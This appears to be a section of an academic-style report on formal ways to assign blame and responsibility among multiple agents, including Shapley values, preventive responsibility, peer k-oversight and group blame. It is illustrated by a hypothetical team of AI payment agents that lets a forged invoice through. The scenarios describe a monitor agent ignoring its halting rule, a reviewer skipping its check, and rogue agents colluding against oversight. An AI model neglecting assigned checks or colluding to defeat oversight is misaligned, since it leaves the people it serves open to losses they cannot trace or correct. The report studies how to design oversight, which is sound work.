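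They compare it with two simpler methods. Marginal contribution blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as it can without violating rationality. In the payment case, it would divide the whole loss among the planner, the sender and the monitor, but it doesn't determine how. The other methods give these results:

| Method | Planner, sender and monitor, each | Reviewers A and B, each | Total |
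|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Average participation | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.94 |

Average participation brings both A's and B's shares much closer to the sender's, so it is no better for identifying the careless reviewer.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic acknowledge this limit and illustrate it with two drivers who collide at a junction. One ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the accident, while the other broke no rule but would probably have avoided it by speeding. Their methods assign more blame to the second driver because only outcomes count. They present these methods as a complement to approaches that judge whether somebody broke a rule.

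### Tests of the methods

The first experiment tested performance monotonicity. One simulated agent moved a figure across a 64-cell grid in which some cells carried heavy penalties. A second agent could overrule any move for a small penalty. It used a model of the first agent to decide when to step in, and the researchers varied the model's accuracy. A method that rewards good performance should assign the second agent the least blame when its model is correct. Average participation and marginal contribution passed this test. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, failed it, so the second agent could have reduced its blame by using a wrong model.

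In the second experiment, four agents repeatedly chose between two levels of a graph. The team gained a point at a step if enough of them chose the lower level and lost a point otherwise, but all four always chose the upper one. The agents had weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the weights of those on the lower level had to reach 1, 7, 9 or 10, depending on the version. At least one, two, three or four agents therefore had to change their behaviour. These rules imply the following totals, as percentages of the shortfall:

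| Agents that had to change | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 100% | 50% | 400% | 100% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 100% | 125% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| At least 3 | 100% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| All 4 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The Banzhaf index assigns more total blame than the shortfall when changing the actions of two agents can be enough to prevent it. Average participation never assigns more than the shortfall, but it assigns only a fifteenth of it when all four agents had to change. If the owners of the payment agents used a method like average participation, the victim would bear most of such a loss. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic also warn that lower penalties give agents less reason to behave well.

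Blackstone consistency requires that uncertainty about agents' policies never increase anyone's blame. It is named after William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An overseer rarely knows an agent's exact policy and has to estimate it from past behaviour. In the experiments, calculating shares from the best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The overseer can meet this requirement by assigning each agent the lowest share it would receive under any set of policies that fits the evidence.

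This protection also reduces the total blame assigned. The cautious version of the Shapley value assigned less blame as uncertainty grew, and the cautious versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned none even when the errors in the estimates were small. Average participation stayed closest to the result it would have given with full knowledge, perhaps partly because it assigns less blame to begin with. Caution also slows the calculation. For the four agents on the graph, a laptop took about 2 seconds to calculate ordinary Shapley values and about 92 seconds to calculate the cautious version, even after the researchers had simplified the search.

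### Calculating shares for many agents

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the value of every group of agents. Five agents form 32 groups, counting the empty one, but 20 agents form more than a million. Baier and colleagues show that computing the shares in their pessimistic version is "#P-complete", which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions to problems whose individual solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast general method for that. Baier and colleagues therefore offer a quicker way to find which parts of a system have any share at all, which saves the most time when few parts do.

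With language-model agents, estimating even one group's value takes a lot of computation, because the overseer has to run the system without the absent agents and the result varies from run to run. Lu and colleagues used 100 tasks and three runs of each, which comes to more than 9,000 runs for all the groups in a five-agent team. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises this reliance on hypothetical variants and proposes identifying contributions from the messages the agents actually exchanged. That avoids the reruns, but the messages don't directly show whether the payment would have gone out without A.

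The usual way to estimate Shapley values is to sample random orders of the agents. For each order, the overseer adds the agents one at a time and records how much each one changes the outcome, then averages each agent's changes over all the sampled orders. With 1,000 random orders in the payment case, the estimate of A's share would typically be within about 0.007 of the true 0.05. Sampling saves no computation with five agents, which have only 120 possible orders, but the number of samples needed for a given precision doesn't have to grow with the number of possible groups.

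For very large populations, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a variant, the Aumann–Shapley value. It raises all agents' inputs together from a baseline, rather than adding agents one at a time, and adds up how strongly the outcome responds to each agent along the way. The paper divides measures of online activity among 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky. Earlier published work had stopped at about 1,000 agents. On one topic, the most-followed 10% of users accounted for 24% of the activity measure, but for 48% in samples of 100 users that favoured prominent accounts. The method needs a measure that changes smoothly, so it would not work for a payment that either goes out or doesn't.

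A method that takes fewer resources is to have a language model predict what would have happened without a given agent. Lu and colleagues found that these predictions disagreed with real runs in 30–52% of cases on the Minecraft-based tasks, mostly because the model predicted success when the team failed. More capable models were not consistently more accurate.

Lu and colleagues had more success with leave-one-out, which removes each agent in turn while keeping the others in place. It needs only six versions of a five-agent team. Its rankings agreed fairly well with those of the Shapley value, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, and it used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. Agreement was much lower, at 0.10 to 0.50, on office tasks where two agents had the same role, because removing either one made little difference while the other remained. For the same reason, leave-one-out would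 give reviewers A and B no share of responsibility for the forged payment.

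## Who could have prevented the outcome

An overseer can ask whether each agent could have prevented the outcome, instead of dividing a fixed total of responsibility among them. An agent has preventive responsibility for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the path to it, the agent had a strategy that would have avoided the outcome whatever the others did. A strategy is a plan for what the agent does at every point where it has a choice.

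In the payment case, the planner could have declined to draft the payment, the sender could have refused to send it, and the monitor could have halted it. No other agent could have undone any of these decisions, so all three have preventive responsibility for the loss. Neither reviewer does, because if one had refused, the other could still have approved the payment. If the company's rules had required both approvals, either reviewer could have blocked the payment, and all five agents would have this responsibility.

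The same three agents pass the but-for test, but the two tests can give different answers. The but-for test holds the other agents' actual decisions fixed, while a preventive strategy has to work against anything they might have done. Suppose B reviews the invoice first and approves it, and A then refuses. B's approval is a but-for cause of the loss. But when B made its decision, it could not rule out that A would approve, so B has no preventive responsibility. If A had refused first, B would have preventive responsibility, because its decision would then have determined whether the payment went ahead.

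Someone can have the power to prevent harm without being at fault for it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a driver who brakes at a yellow light because he wants to obey the law. A lorry behind him can't stop in time, whether or not its driver brakes, and hits his car. Only the careful driver could have prevented the collision, by driving on, so he alone has preventive responsibility for it. The sender in the payment case is in much the same position.

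Mu and Najib use a looser definition, in which an agent is responsible if it belongs to some group whose actions together guaranteed the outcome, but would not have guaranteed it without that agent's. All five payment agents are responsible in this sense, including both reviewers, so the overseer can no longer tell from the verdict which agents could have stopped the payment on their own.

### Frankfurt's objection

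Researchers usually trace preventive responsibility to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and his "principle of alternate possibilities", under which people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) stated the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* to argue that it is false, although Jiang and Naumov call it his definition of responsibility.

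In Frankfurt's counterexample, a man called Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will force him, perhaps with a threat, a potion or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt argues that he is still exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, who had no influence on what happened.

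A similar case can arise with the payment agents. Suppose an attacker has taken over the payment software and would cancel any halt the monitor issued. The monitor ignores its rule and issues no halt, so the attacker has nothing to cancel. The monitor behaved exactly as before, but it now has no preventive responsibility because no strategy available to it would have prevented the loss. An overseer who relied on the definition would clear the monitor because of an attacker who never intervened.

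Philosophers disagree about how much such cases prove. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) reports that David Widerker and Robert Kane considered Frankfurt's thought experiment fundamentally flawed, and offers a new one meant to avoid their objections. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that Frankfurt-style cases should not persuade anyone who starts from the common-sense view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

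Preventive responsibility also goes further than the principle it comes from, which makes the ability to do otherwise necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. The careful driver could have done otherwise, but the principle doesn't imply that he is to blame. It is therefore safer to treat preventive responsibility as a measure of power, which an overseer can use without taking a side on Frankfurt's argument.

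### Avoiding a part in the harm

Braham and van Hees also require that a responsible agent had an opportunity to do otherwise, alongside agency and a causal contribution. But they ask whether the agent could have avoided being a cause of the outcome, which is easier than preventing the outcome. Under NESS, their test of causation, all five payment agents caused the loss.

In one theory, an option's "avoidance potential" is the number of situations the agent could expect in which choosing that option would not make it a cause of the outcome. An agent that caused the outcome is responsible if a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential than the option it chose. A later version of the theory weights the situations by how likely the agent thought they were.

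In one example, two snipers shoot a victim at the same time, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. The first sniper could not have saved the victim, but he could have avoided being one of the killers, so he is responsible. The same reasoning applies to the monitor, which would have had no part in the loss if it had issued a halt, even though the attacker would have cancelled the halt.

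An agent is responsible only if it had a reasonable alternative. A driver who hands his car to an armed carjacker is not responsible for a bank robbery the carjacker then commits with it, because the driver could have been killed for resisting. In the payment case, the planner and the sender could have avoided contributing to the loss only by disobeying their instructions, and B only by rejecting a draft that had passed its check. If the overseer considers those alternatives unreasonable, only A and the monitor are responsible, and they are also the two that breached a duty.

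This verdict is more useful than the one based on power alone, but it depends mostly on the overseer's judgement of what was reasonable. Braham and van Hees deliberately leave that standard open. If the overseer thought any agent could reasonably refuse to take part in any payment, all five would be responsible.

Their account also assumes that agents choose once, know all the options and know what each combination of choices leads to. It has trouble with conditional plans. An assassin who plans to shoot only if a colleague has not already poisoned the victim counts as a cause of the death even when he never fires. Backup agents often have plans like this, so an overseer would need to apply the test to what they actually did.

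### Three factories and three lakes

Whether anyone could have prevented a harm depends on the order in which the agents act and who controls each decision. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, show this with three factories, F1, F2 and F3, that must dispose of a pollutant. F1 can dump it in lake A or B, F2 in B or C, and F3 in C or A. The harm is the death of fish in any lake, which happens if two factories choose the same lake.

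If all three factories choose at once, nobody is ever responsible. Whatever F1 does, for example, F2 and F3 might both choose lake C. The other two factories have the same problem, so none of them has a strategy certain to save all the fish.

Now suppose that the factories act in order and each knows the earlier choices. What F3 can do depends on the first two:

| F1 chooses | F2 chooses | What F3 can do | Responsible if fish die |
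|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Save all the fish by choosing C | F3 |
| A | C | Nothing, since both of its lakes already have pollutant | Nobody |
| B | B | Nothing, since the fish in B will die anyway | Nobody |
| B | C | Save all the fish by choosing A | F3 |

Six of the eight possible sequences kill fish. F3 is responsible in two of them, and the other four are responsibility gaps.

Giving one company control of several factories can close the gaps, but only if it controls the right ones. If a company runs F1 and F2, the gaps remain, because F3 can still ruin any plan the company makes. A company that runs F2 and F3 can respond to either choice by F1 and save every lake, so it is responsible whenever fish die.

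F2 makes the harm unavoidable when it chooses C after F1 has chosen A, so someone might object that F2 is plainly to blame. Mohsen and Naumov treat this as a separate concept, "seeing to" the harm, which applies to an agent whose action removed the last chance of a safe outcome. At most one agent in a sequence can meet this condition, and in the payment case it is the monitor.

Another way to hold F2 responsible is to ask who could have made sure that somebody would be responsible. If F2 had chosen B after F1 chose A, the fish could have died only through a bad choice by F3, and F3 would have been responsible. F2 therefore has "second-order" responsibility. The same holds when F1 chooses B, so second-order responsibility covers all four gaps. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) extends the idea to further orders and shows that no gap remains once the order is at least the number of agents.

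Making agents act in order doesn't always ensure that one of them could have prevented the outcome. Jiang and Naumov give the example of many American states, where a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board decides first, it can't save the prisoner alone, and if it refuses, the governor can't overrule it. An innocent prisoner can therefore die without anyone having preventive responsibility. The same is true if the governor decides first.

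Reviewers A and B are in the same position, since one approval is enough for the payment and neither reviewer can undo the other's approval. The payment case has no responsibility gap only because three other agents could have stopped the payment. If ordinary software drafted and sent payments and there were no monitor, nobody would be responsible for a forged payment that both reviewers approved.

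### Peer oversight

Mohsen and Naumov also ask how to arrange decisions so that several agents are responsible for every harm. A system has "peer k-oversight" if at least k agents have preventive responsibility for each harmful outcome it can reach. One-oversight therefore means there are no responsibility gaps.

Their example doubles the number of factories to six. F4, F5 and F6 have the same choices as F1, F2 and F3, and the factories act in numerical order. Each lake now has four factories, and its fish die only if all four dump there. One AI agent in charge of all six factories could easily spread the pollutant evenly, so it would be responsible for any fish deaths, but nobody else could correct its mistakes.

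The company instead uses three agents. One controls F1 and F4, another F2 and F5, and the last F3 and F6. After the first three factories have acted, there are two possibilities:

- Each lake has received one load. At most two more can reach any lake, so all the fish survive.
- One lake has received two loads, another one and the third none. Only the lake with two loads is in danger. Two of the remaining factories can reach it, and different agents control them. Either agent can save the fish by choosing another lake.

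If fish die, at least two agents therefore had the power to prevent it. Two agents are enough for this. If one controls F1 to F3 and the other F4 to F6, each can send one load to each lake from its own factories. The other agent can add at most two, so no lake receives more than three.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of the decisions achieves k-oversight, another division achieves it with only k agents. They also give an algorithm that determines whether k-oversight is possible and, if it is, assigns the decisions.

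The algorithm ranks decisions by how far they are from unavoidable harm. A harmful outcome has rank 0 and a safe one has infinite rank. For a process without loops, the ranking works backwards from the end:

rank of a decision = the smaller of (the highest rank it can lead to) and (the lowest rank it can lead to, plus 1)

The rank of the opening decision is the largest k for which k-oversight is possible. In the payment case, with A reviewing before B, the ranks are:

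1. The monitor can choose between a loss and safety, so its decision has rank 1.
2. The sender can pass the payment to the monitor or stop it, which gives rank 2.
3. If A has refused, B's decision has rank 3. If A has approved, B's decision changes nothing and has rank 2, like the sender's. A's own decision has rank 3.
4. The planner's decision has rank 4.

To achieve four-oversight, the company gives each of four agents all the decisions of one rank. Each agent can always keep the rank from falling. Since the rank never drops by more than one at a time, the process can reach a loss only if each agent lets the rank fall at some point.

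The existing payment system guarantees only three responsible agents, though the same rules allow more. The simplest improvement is to let one agent do both reviews. That agent could then block any payment by refusing twice, and would be responsible for every loss along with the planner, the sender and the monitor. The company would lose little protection, because under a one-approval rule a second reviewer mainly adds another way for a forgery to get through. Requiring both approvals would raise the number of responsible agents to five, but that changes the rules as well as who makes the decisions.

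The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows manageably with the size of the decision graph, which maps all possible situations and choices. But the graph can be enormous. Six factories produce 64 end points, and 20 yes-or-no decisions produce more than a million. Jiang and Naumov study systems described by a short logical formula instead. They show that checking such a system for gaps is "Π₃-complete", and that checking whether several agents can be responsible at once is "Π₂-complete". Computer scientists believe both problems are harder than NP-complete ones. These results are compatible with the polynomial-time algorithm because a short formula can describe a huge graph.

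Mohsen and Naumov present peer oversight as a safeguard against unreliable agents. Two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and in general (k+1)-oversight protects against k rogue agents that collude. This protection depends on the remaining agent using its power to refuse. The payment system has three-oversight and no rogue agents, yet it lost 100,000 because the planner and the sender had no reason to refuse. The number k can also be misleading if the agents are copies of one model, because a forgery that deceives one copy will probably deceive the others.

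### Is it bad for several agents to be responsible?

A year earlier, Naumov and his co-authors had described the same overlap as a defect. They call it "diffusion of responsibility" when two or more agents are responsible for an outcome. Two-oversight requires such diffusion for every harm. Jiang and Naumov argue that diffusion leads to a "circle of blame", in which each party blames another, and to the bystander effect, in which people who could help leave it to others.

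*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) illustrates diffusion with an example from the United States Constitution. Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have made the bill law by signing it, and Congress could have done so by overriding the veto, so both are responsible for its failure.

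When two agents decide in turn, diffusion of responsibility can provably be avoided only if one of them is a dictator, meaning an agent that can guarantee any of the possible decisions whatever the other does. With more agents, the process must be an "elected dictatorship", in which every path reaches a point where some agent can dictate the result. For example, a veto causes diffusion if one agent can end the process early with a "no" and a later agent can still choose either answer. Both could have prevented a "yes", so both are responsible for it.

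The theorem applies only when agents act one after another and know all the earlier moves. A majority vote by secret ballot has no dictator and no diffusion of responsibility. But this is hardly an improvement, because with three or more voters, no voter can guarantee either result, so nobody is ever responsible.

Naumov and Tao (2025) reach a similar conclusion about responsibility gaps in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. They prove that a process with two possible outcomes and no hidden information is free of these gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. In one example, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which decides by majority vote. No committee member is ever responsible, but the dean always is, even when the committee decides, because the dean could have decided the other way at the start.

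This is consistent with the payment case, which has no dictator at the start and no gap when money is lost, because Naumov and Tao require a responsible agent for both outcomes, not only the harmful one. Suppose a genuine invoice arrives and the planner fails to draft the payment. The planner could not have guaranteed that the supplier would be paid, because the other agents might have blocked the payment, and no other agent could have guaranteed it either. The system therefore has a gap for unpaid invoices. A company that worries only about fraud can accept that gap, but its suppliers may not.

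The theorem also fails when there are three outcomes. One agent may be able to prevent each one individually, and so be responsible for whichever occurs, without being able to guarantee any of them.

The mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 are therefore consistent, and the disagreement is about whether overlap is desirable. The case against it comes from research on people, and none of these papers tests whether AI agents hold back when others could also act. The case for it is stronger before a harm than afterwards. Three agents that can each stop a payment are safer than one if they have independent reasons to use that power. After a loss, the company can't tell from a list of three responsible agents which one to correct. But if it has told one particular agent to stop such payments, the overlap need not lead the agents to blame one another.

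### Responsibility for different parts of an outcome

The drawback is different if agents can be responsible for different features of the same outcome. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees imagine a hiring committee that chooses between Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is tied, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Whoever voted for Alice is responsible for the choice of a social choice theorist but not for the choice of a man, while the member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the choice of a man but not for the choice of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

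Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation. They call a feature of the outcome a "void" if nobody is responsible for it. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to decide between a station and a café, and they go to different places. Neither had an option that made missing the other less likely, so neither is responsible for the failed meeting.

They prove that a procedure with neither voids nor fragmentation must have a dictator. They reject dictatorship because it concentrates power and is often impossible in practice. They also reject voids, which could let culpable managers escape responsibility after disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak. The remaining option is fragmentation, but its drawback is that an overseer must decide which features matter more before judging which agent is more responsible, and the agents' owners can contest that decision.

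The theorem's conditions limit what it implies for the payment case. It requires at least three outcomes, so it applies only if the system can do something besides paying or not paying, such as holding a payment for investigation. It guarantees a void or fragmentation only in some possible course of events, which may be an unlikely one. It also assumes that the option most likely to make an agent a cause of some feature is the least likely to make that agent a cause of the opposite. Braham and van Hees acknowledge that it may be hard to establish when this is true.

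The four theorems apply to different kinds of process:

| Result | How the agents act | Outcomes | What somebody may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding diffusion takes an elected dictatorship | In turn, knowing all earlier moves | Two or more | Every outcome |
| Avoiding gaps takes an elected dictatorship | In turn or together, knowing all earlier steps | Exactly two | Both outcomes |
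| Avoiding voids and fragmentation takes a dictator | All at once, with beliefs about each other | Three or more | Every feature of every outcome |
| k agents are enough for k-oversight | In turn, knowing the current situation | Any number, each harmful or safe | Harmful outcomes only |

### Power without knowledge

An agent may have been able to prevent a harm but had no way to know how. In an example from Naumov and Tao's work on gaps, Alice holds a short and a long straw so that they look the same, and Bob pulls the wrong one. Bob has preventive responsibility for the outcome because pulling the other straw would have avoided it. Naumov and Tao consider this unacceptable, so they also require that the agent knew how to avoid the outcome. This usually means that the same action would have worked in every situation the agent could not tell apart from the real one.

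This condition doesn't excuse the sender. The sender couldn't tell a forged invoice with two approvals from a genuine one, but it knew that refusing to send the money would prevent a fraudulent loss either way. The same is true of the planner, since an agent that can avoid a harm by doing nothing always knows how to avoid it.

The verdict changes if the overseer also counts an unpaid genuine invoice as a harm. The sender should then refuse the forged invoice but pay the genuine one, so no single action is right in both situations. The sender and the planner are no longer responsible. The monitor is still responsible if its halting rule singles out bad payments, because it could recognise this one and had the final decision.

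But the broader definition of harm can also excuse a careless agent. Suppose the rules require both approvals. Reviewer A could have checked the bank details, discovered the forgery and refused it. If the invoice had been genuine, however, A could not have guaranteed its payment, because another agent might have blocked it. Before the check, A therefore had no strategy that was certain to avoid both harms, so it is not responsible under the formal condition. A is excused because of what other agents might have done to a different invoice, even though checking this one was its job.

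Hidden information also weakens the theorem about gaps. Naumov and Tao change the straw-drawing example so that Bob and Alice compete for an elected office, and Bob may give up instead of drawing. Bob knows how to lose, by giving up, but not how to win. If he draws and loses, nobody is responsible for the result, although he had the power to bring about either outcome.

Agents can also be wrong about each other. Braham and van Hees describe "epistemic voids", in which everyone has a false but justified belief that rules out the situations in which their own choice would matter. They consider such voids rare in committees, but admit that their argument for this is less convincing elsewhere. Suppose the planner, the reviewers and the sender all justifiably believe that the monitor catches every forgery. None of them expects to contribute to a loss, so on Braham and van Hees's account only the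 monitor is responsible. If the monitor also justifiably believes that the reviewers never approve a forgery, no agent is responsible.

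## When the group is responsible and its members seem not to be

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) describe 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks ten others will very likely overfish, so he sees no point in holding back. All 100 overfish, and the fish die.

No fisherman could have saved the fish by changing only his own behaviour, and each was right about what the others would do. An overseer who judges each fisherman separately will therefore find almost nobody to blame, although together they could have saved the fish.

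### Blame for failing to coordinate

Friedenberg and Halpern build on a measure of individual blame that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). The overseer starts from what the agent believed before it acted and works out how much a different action would have lowered the probability of harm. The result is then discounted for the extra cost of that action:

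blame = (fall in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost) / N

N is larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. If the agent had several alternatives, the one that gives the highest blame counts. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, the cost was so high that he deserves little blame for Tom's death. As with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, the overseer can use the beliefs an agent should have had instead of the ones it did have.

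Each fisherman's blame is close to 0 because his own restraint would hardly have changed the probability that the fish would die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found this disconcerting, since the fishermen's blame would be close to 1 if they were a single agent.

Friedenberg and Halpern apply the same formula to groups. The alternatives are now the situations the group could have brought about by coordinating, and the extra cost includes the cost of coordinating. The fishermen might have lobbied for catch limits or fined anyone who overfished. Their blame as a group depends on whether they could have done so and at what cost, not on whether they wanted to. It is close to 0 if no two of them spoke the same language, and high if fines would have been effective at little cost.

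The philosopher Virginia Held made a related argument in 1970 about strangers who watch an assault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought they could be responsible as a group for failing to organise themselves, if together they could have stopped the violence. The formula also accounts for how difficult that would have been.

In the payment case, suppose again that reviewer A thinks B is 90% likely to approve, and that the overseer judges A as if it had done its check and knew about the forgery. The probability of a loss is 1 if A approves and 0.9 if A refuses, so A's own effect is only 0.1. If both reviewers refuse, there is no loss, so their joint effect is 1.

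The easiest way for them to coordinate was for A to check the bank details and tell B what it found. That would have taken one message, so the discount is small and the reviewers' group blame is close to 1. If the company had barred them from communicating, perhaps to keep their reviews independent, coordination would have been harder and their group blame lower.

Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame among its members with the Shapley value. If we ignore costs and use A's beliefs, A adds 0.1 when it joins first and 1 when it joins after B, so its share is the average, 0.55. B's share is 0.45, almost half the blame, although B did its own check correctly. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that the law also considers how far someone departed from a norm, and leave this to future work.

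They illustrate the method with a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Everyone wants the bill to pass, but some members have outside reasons to vote against it. Five vote no, so it fails. The first member votes no and thinks each of the others is 60% likely to vote yes. She believes that members can apply social pressure at a cost of 100 each, and that each one who does so would raise everybody's chance of voting yes by five percentage points. Changing her vote would cost her 2,000.

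If all seven had applied pressure, the bill's chance of passing would have risen from about 54% to almost 100%. After the discount for cost, the group's blame is 0.390. The results change with the member's vote and beliefs:

| Member | Group's blame | Member's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Voted no, with the beliefs above | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Could have changed her vote for 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Thought pressure would add only three points per member | 0.317 | 0.079 |
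| Thought the others were only 40% likely to vote yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The member who voted yes still bears a little blame because she could have put pressure on her colleagues. When such pressure is less effective, the group's blame falls, but a member's own blame rises slightly because her vote matters more if she can't influence the others.

These figures depend on costs and a value of N that somebody has to choose, and the method allows each agent only one action. The method also assumes that members' shares must add up to the group's blame. The philosopher David Cooper denied that they always can. He compared some groups to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, so no ingredient produces a specific part of the flavour.

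### Groups as agents in their own right

So far, this report has treated the group only as a set of individuals who could have done better together. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that some organised groups are themselves agents and can be responsible even when none of their members are.

One of List's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company that ran it, but nobody was held legally responsible to an extent that seemed to match the harm. List doesn't think this alone proves that the company was responsible. Perhaps some harms have no responsible agent, as when pedestrians cause a stampede that nobody could have foreseen.

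He therefore asks what makes anything an agent, using a theory he developed with Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Even a thermostat meets these conditions. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent must meet three more:

- **Moral agency:** it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and act on those judgements.
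- **Relevant information:** it has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to make them.
- **Free choice:** it has control over what it does.

List thinks a company can meet all these conditions if it has suitable procedures, whereas a crowd of pedestrians can't. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs act together, but they don't form a third agent.

A group's view can also differ from the views of all its members. List's example is a court with three judges, but the same thing could happen in the payment system. Suppose the company uses three reviewers and pays an invoice only if the bank details are genuine, the goods have arrived and the amount is correct:

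| Reviewer | Bank details genuine? | Goods received? | Amount correct? | Would pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the system takes a majority vote on each question and combines the answers, it pays the invoice, even though all three reviewers would have refused. If the reviewers vote directly on whether to pay, the system refuses. More generally, a group that votes on several connected questions can't always follow the majority on every one and remain consistent, so it must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject.

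List concludes that there is no general way to pass a group's responsibility on to its members. A rule that blames whoever supported the decision would blame nobody here, because no member supported it. But the overseer may still find members at fault by looking at their separate answers. If only the bank details were false, reviewers 1 and 2 got that question wrong and reviewer 3 got everything right. Each question passed by two votes to one, so either reviewer 1 or reviewer 2 could have stopped the payment by answering the bank details question correctly.

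The argument is stronger if reviewers 1 and 2 had good reasons for their answers, because then only the rule for combining votes needs correcting, and that rule belongs to the group and not to any reviewer. Held similarly thought that a full description of an organised group has to include how it makes decisions.

Critics doubt that a group controls its actions in the way responsibility requires. List and Pettit reply that control is no harder to explain for groups than for individuals, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this doesn't explain what a group's control consists of. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes another objection, from Manuel Velasquez, who argued that a company's actions always originate in its members and that we can say only that groups act as if they had intentions. Fourie classes the legal agency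 of companies as conventional but the moral agency of human groups as contested.

### Passing all responsibility to the members

The philosopher Jan Narveson holds that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility. Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, agrees and explains how a group's responsibility passes to its members, leaving none for the group. His main argument, a practical one, is that blaming a group gives nobody a reason to change if no member has to do anything differently.

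Like Zimmerman in the boulder example, Ludwig rejects the idea that members split the blame. In one of his cases, ten men beat another man to death, and each lands an equal share of the blows. Ludwig thinks each man is as responsible as if he had acted alone, because each intended to bring about the death. That remains true even if nine men's blows would have been enough, just as a gunman who fires two fatal shots at once is no less guilty because one shot would have been enough.

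The same can apply to people who are not working together. Suppose an aquarium pays ten men a dollar for every bucket of water they pour into a tank. They work independently, but each keeps pouring after seeing that a toddler has fallen in and will drown when the tank is full. Ludwig holds each man fully responsible for the death, because each foresaw it and none caused a separate part of it.

He reaches a different conclusion when the harm is the sum of separate parts. If an armoured car overturns and 20 bystanders each take $1,000, each is responsible for only $1,000 of the $20,000 loss.

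On Ludwig's account, every fisherman who foresaw the death of the fish is fully responsible. If all 100 were alike and coordination would have been easy, the Shapley value would give each only about 0.01. An overseer can't use Ludwig's account to divide a bill, but it prevents a fisherman from using the other 99 as an excuse.

In the payment case, no agent caused a separate part of the loss. Reviewer A and the monitor should have foreseen that neglecting their duties could let a forgery through, so each would answer for the full 100,000. The planner, B and the sender had no reason to expect a loss. This matches the overseer's findings about fault, but Ludwig made his argument for people with intentions and moral duties. He largely leaves aside roles and delegation, which are central to the payment case. He says only that someone who fails in a role can sometimes bear all the responsibility,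 and that whoever carelessly assigned the role may share it.

### A test for groups of AI systems

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group counts as one agent if a model of it as a single agent pursuing a goal correctly predicts what it does, including how its behaviour changes when somebody intervenes, for example by changing the consequences of its actions. This test doesn't depend on what the group's members think or intend.

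The test requires two causal models, a detailed one that includes every agent and a simpler one that treats the group as a unit. The researchers translate each intervention in the detailed model into one in the simpler model. If both models always give the same results, the simpler one is a valid description of the group.

Their first example is an "actor-critic" system, a common design for AI that learns from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims only to predict accurately and the actor only to get a high prediction, so neither aims at the reward itself. But if a different action starts to bring more reward, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to it. The pair therefore behaves like one agent that seeks reward.

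Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and used a model of each country as a single agent to predict the new pollution levels. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the result under the original preferences:

| How each country decides | Change in error compared with the baseline |
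|---|---|
| Chooses the greatest total benefit, with payments that encourage honest voting | 95.0% lower |
| Follows the median vote | 88.6% lower |
| Lets a randomly chosen citizen decide | 9.3% higher |

So whether it helped to treat a country as one agent depended on how its citizens' votes were combined. The simulation was a proof of concept with deliberately simple assumptions.

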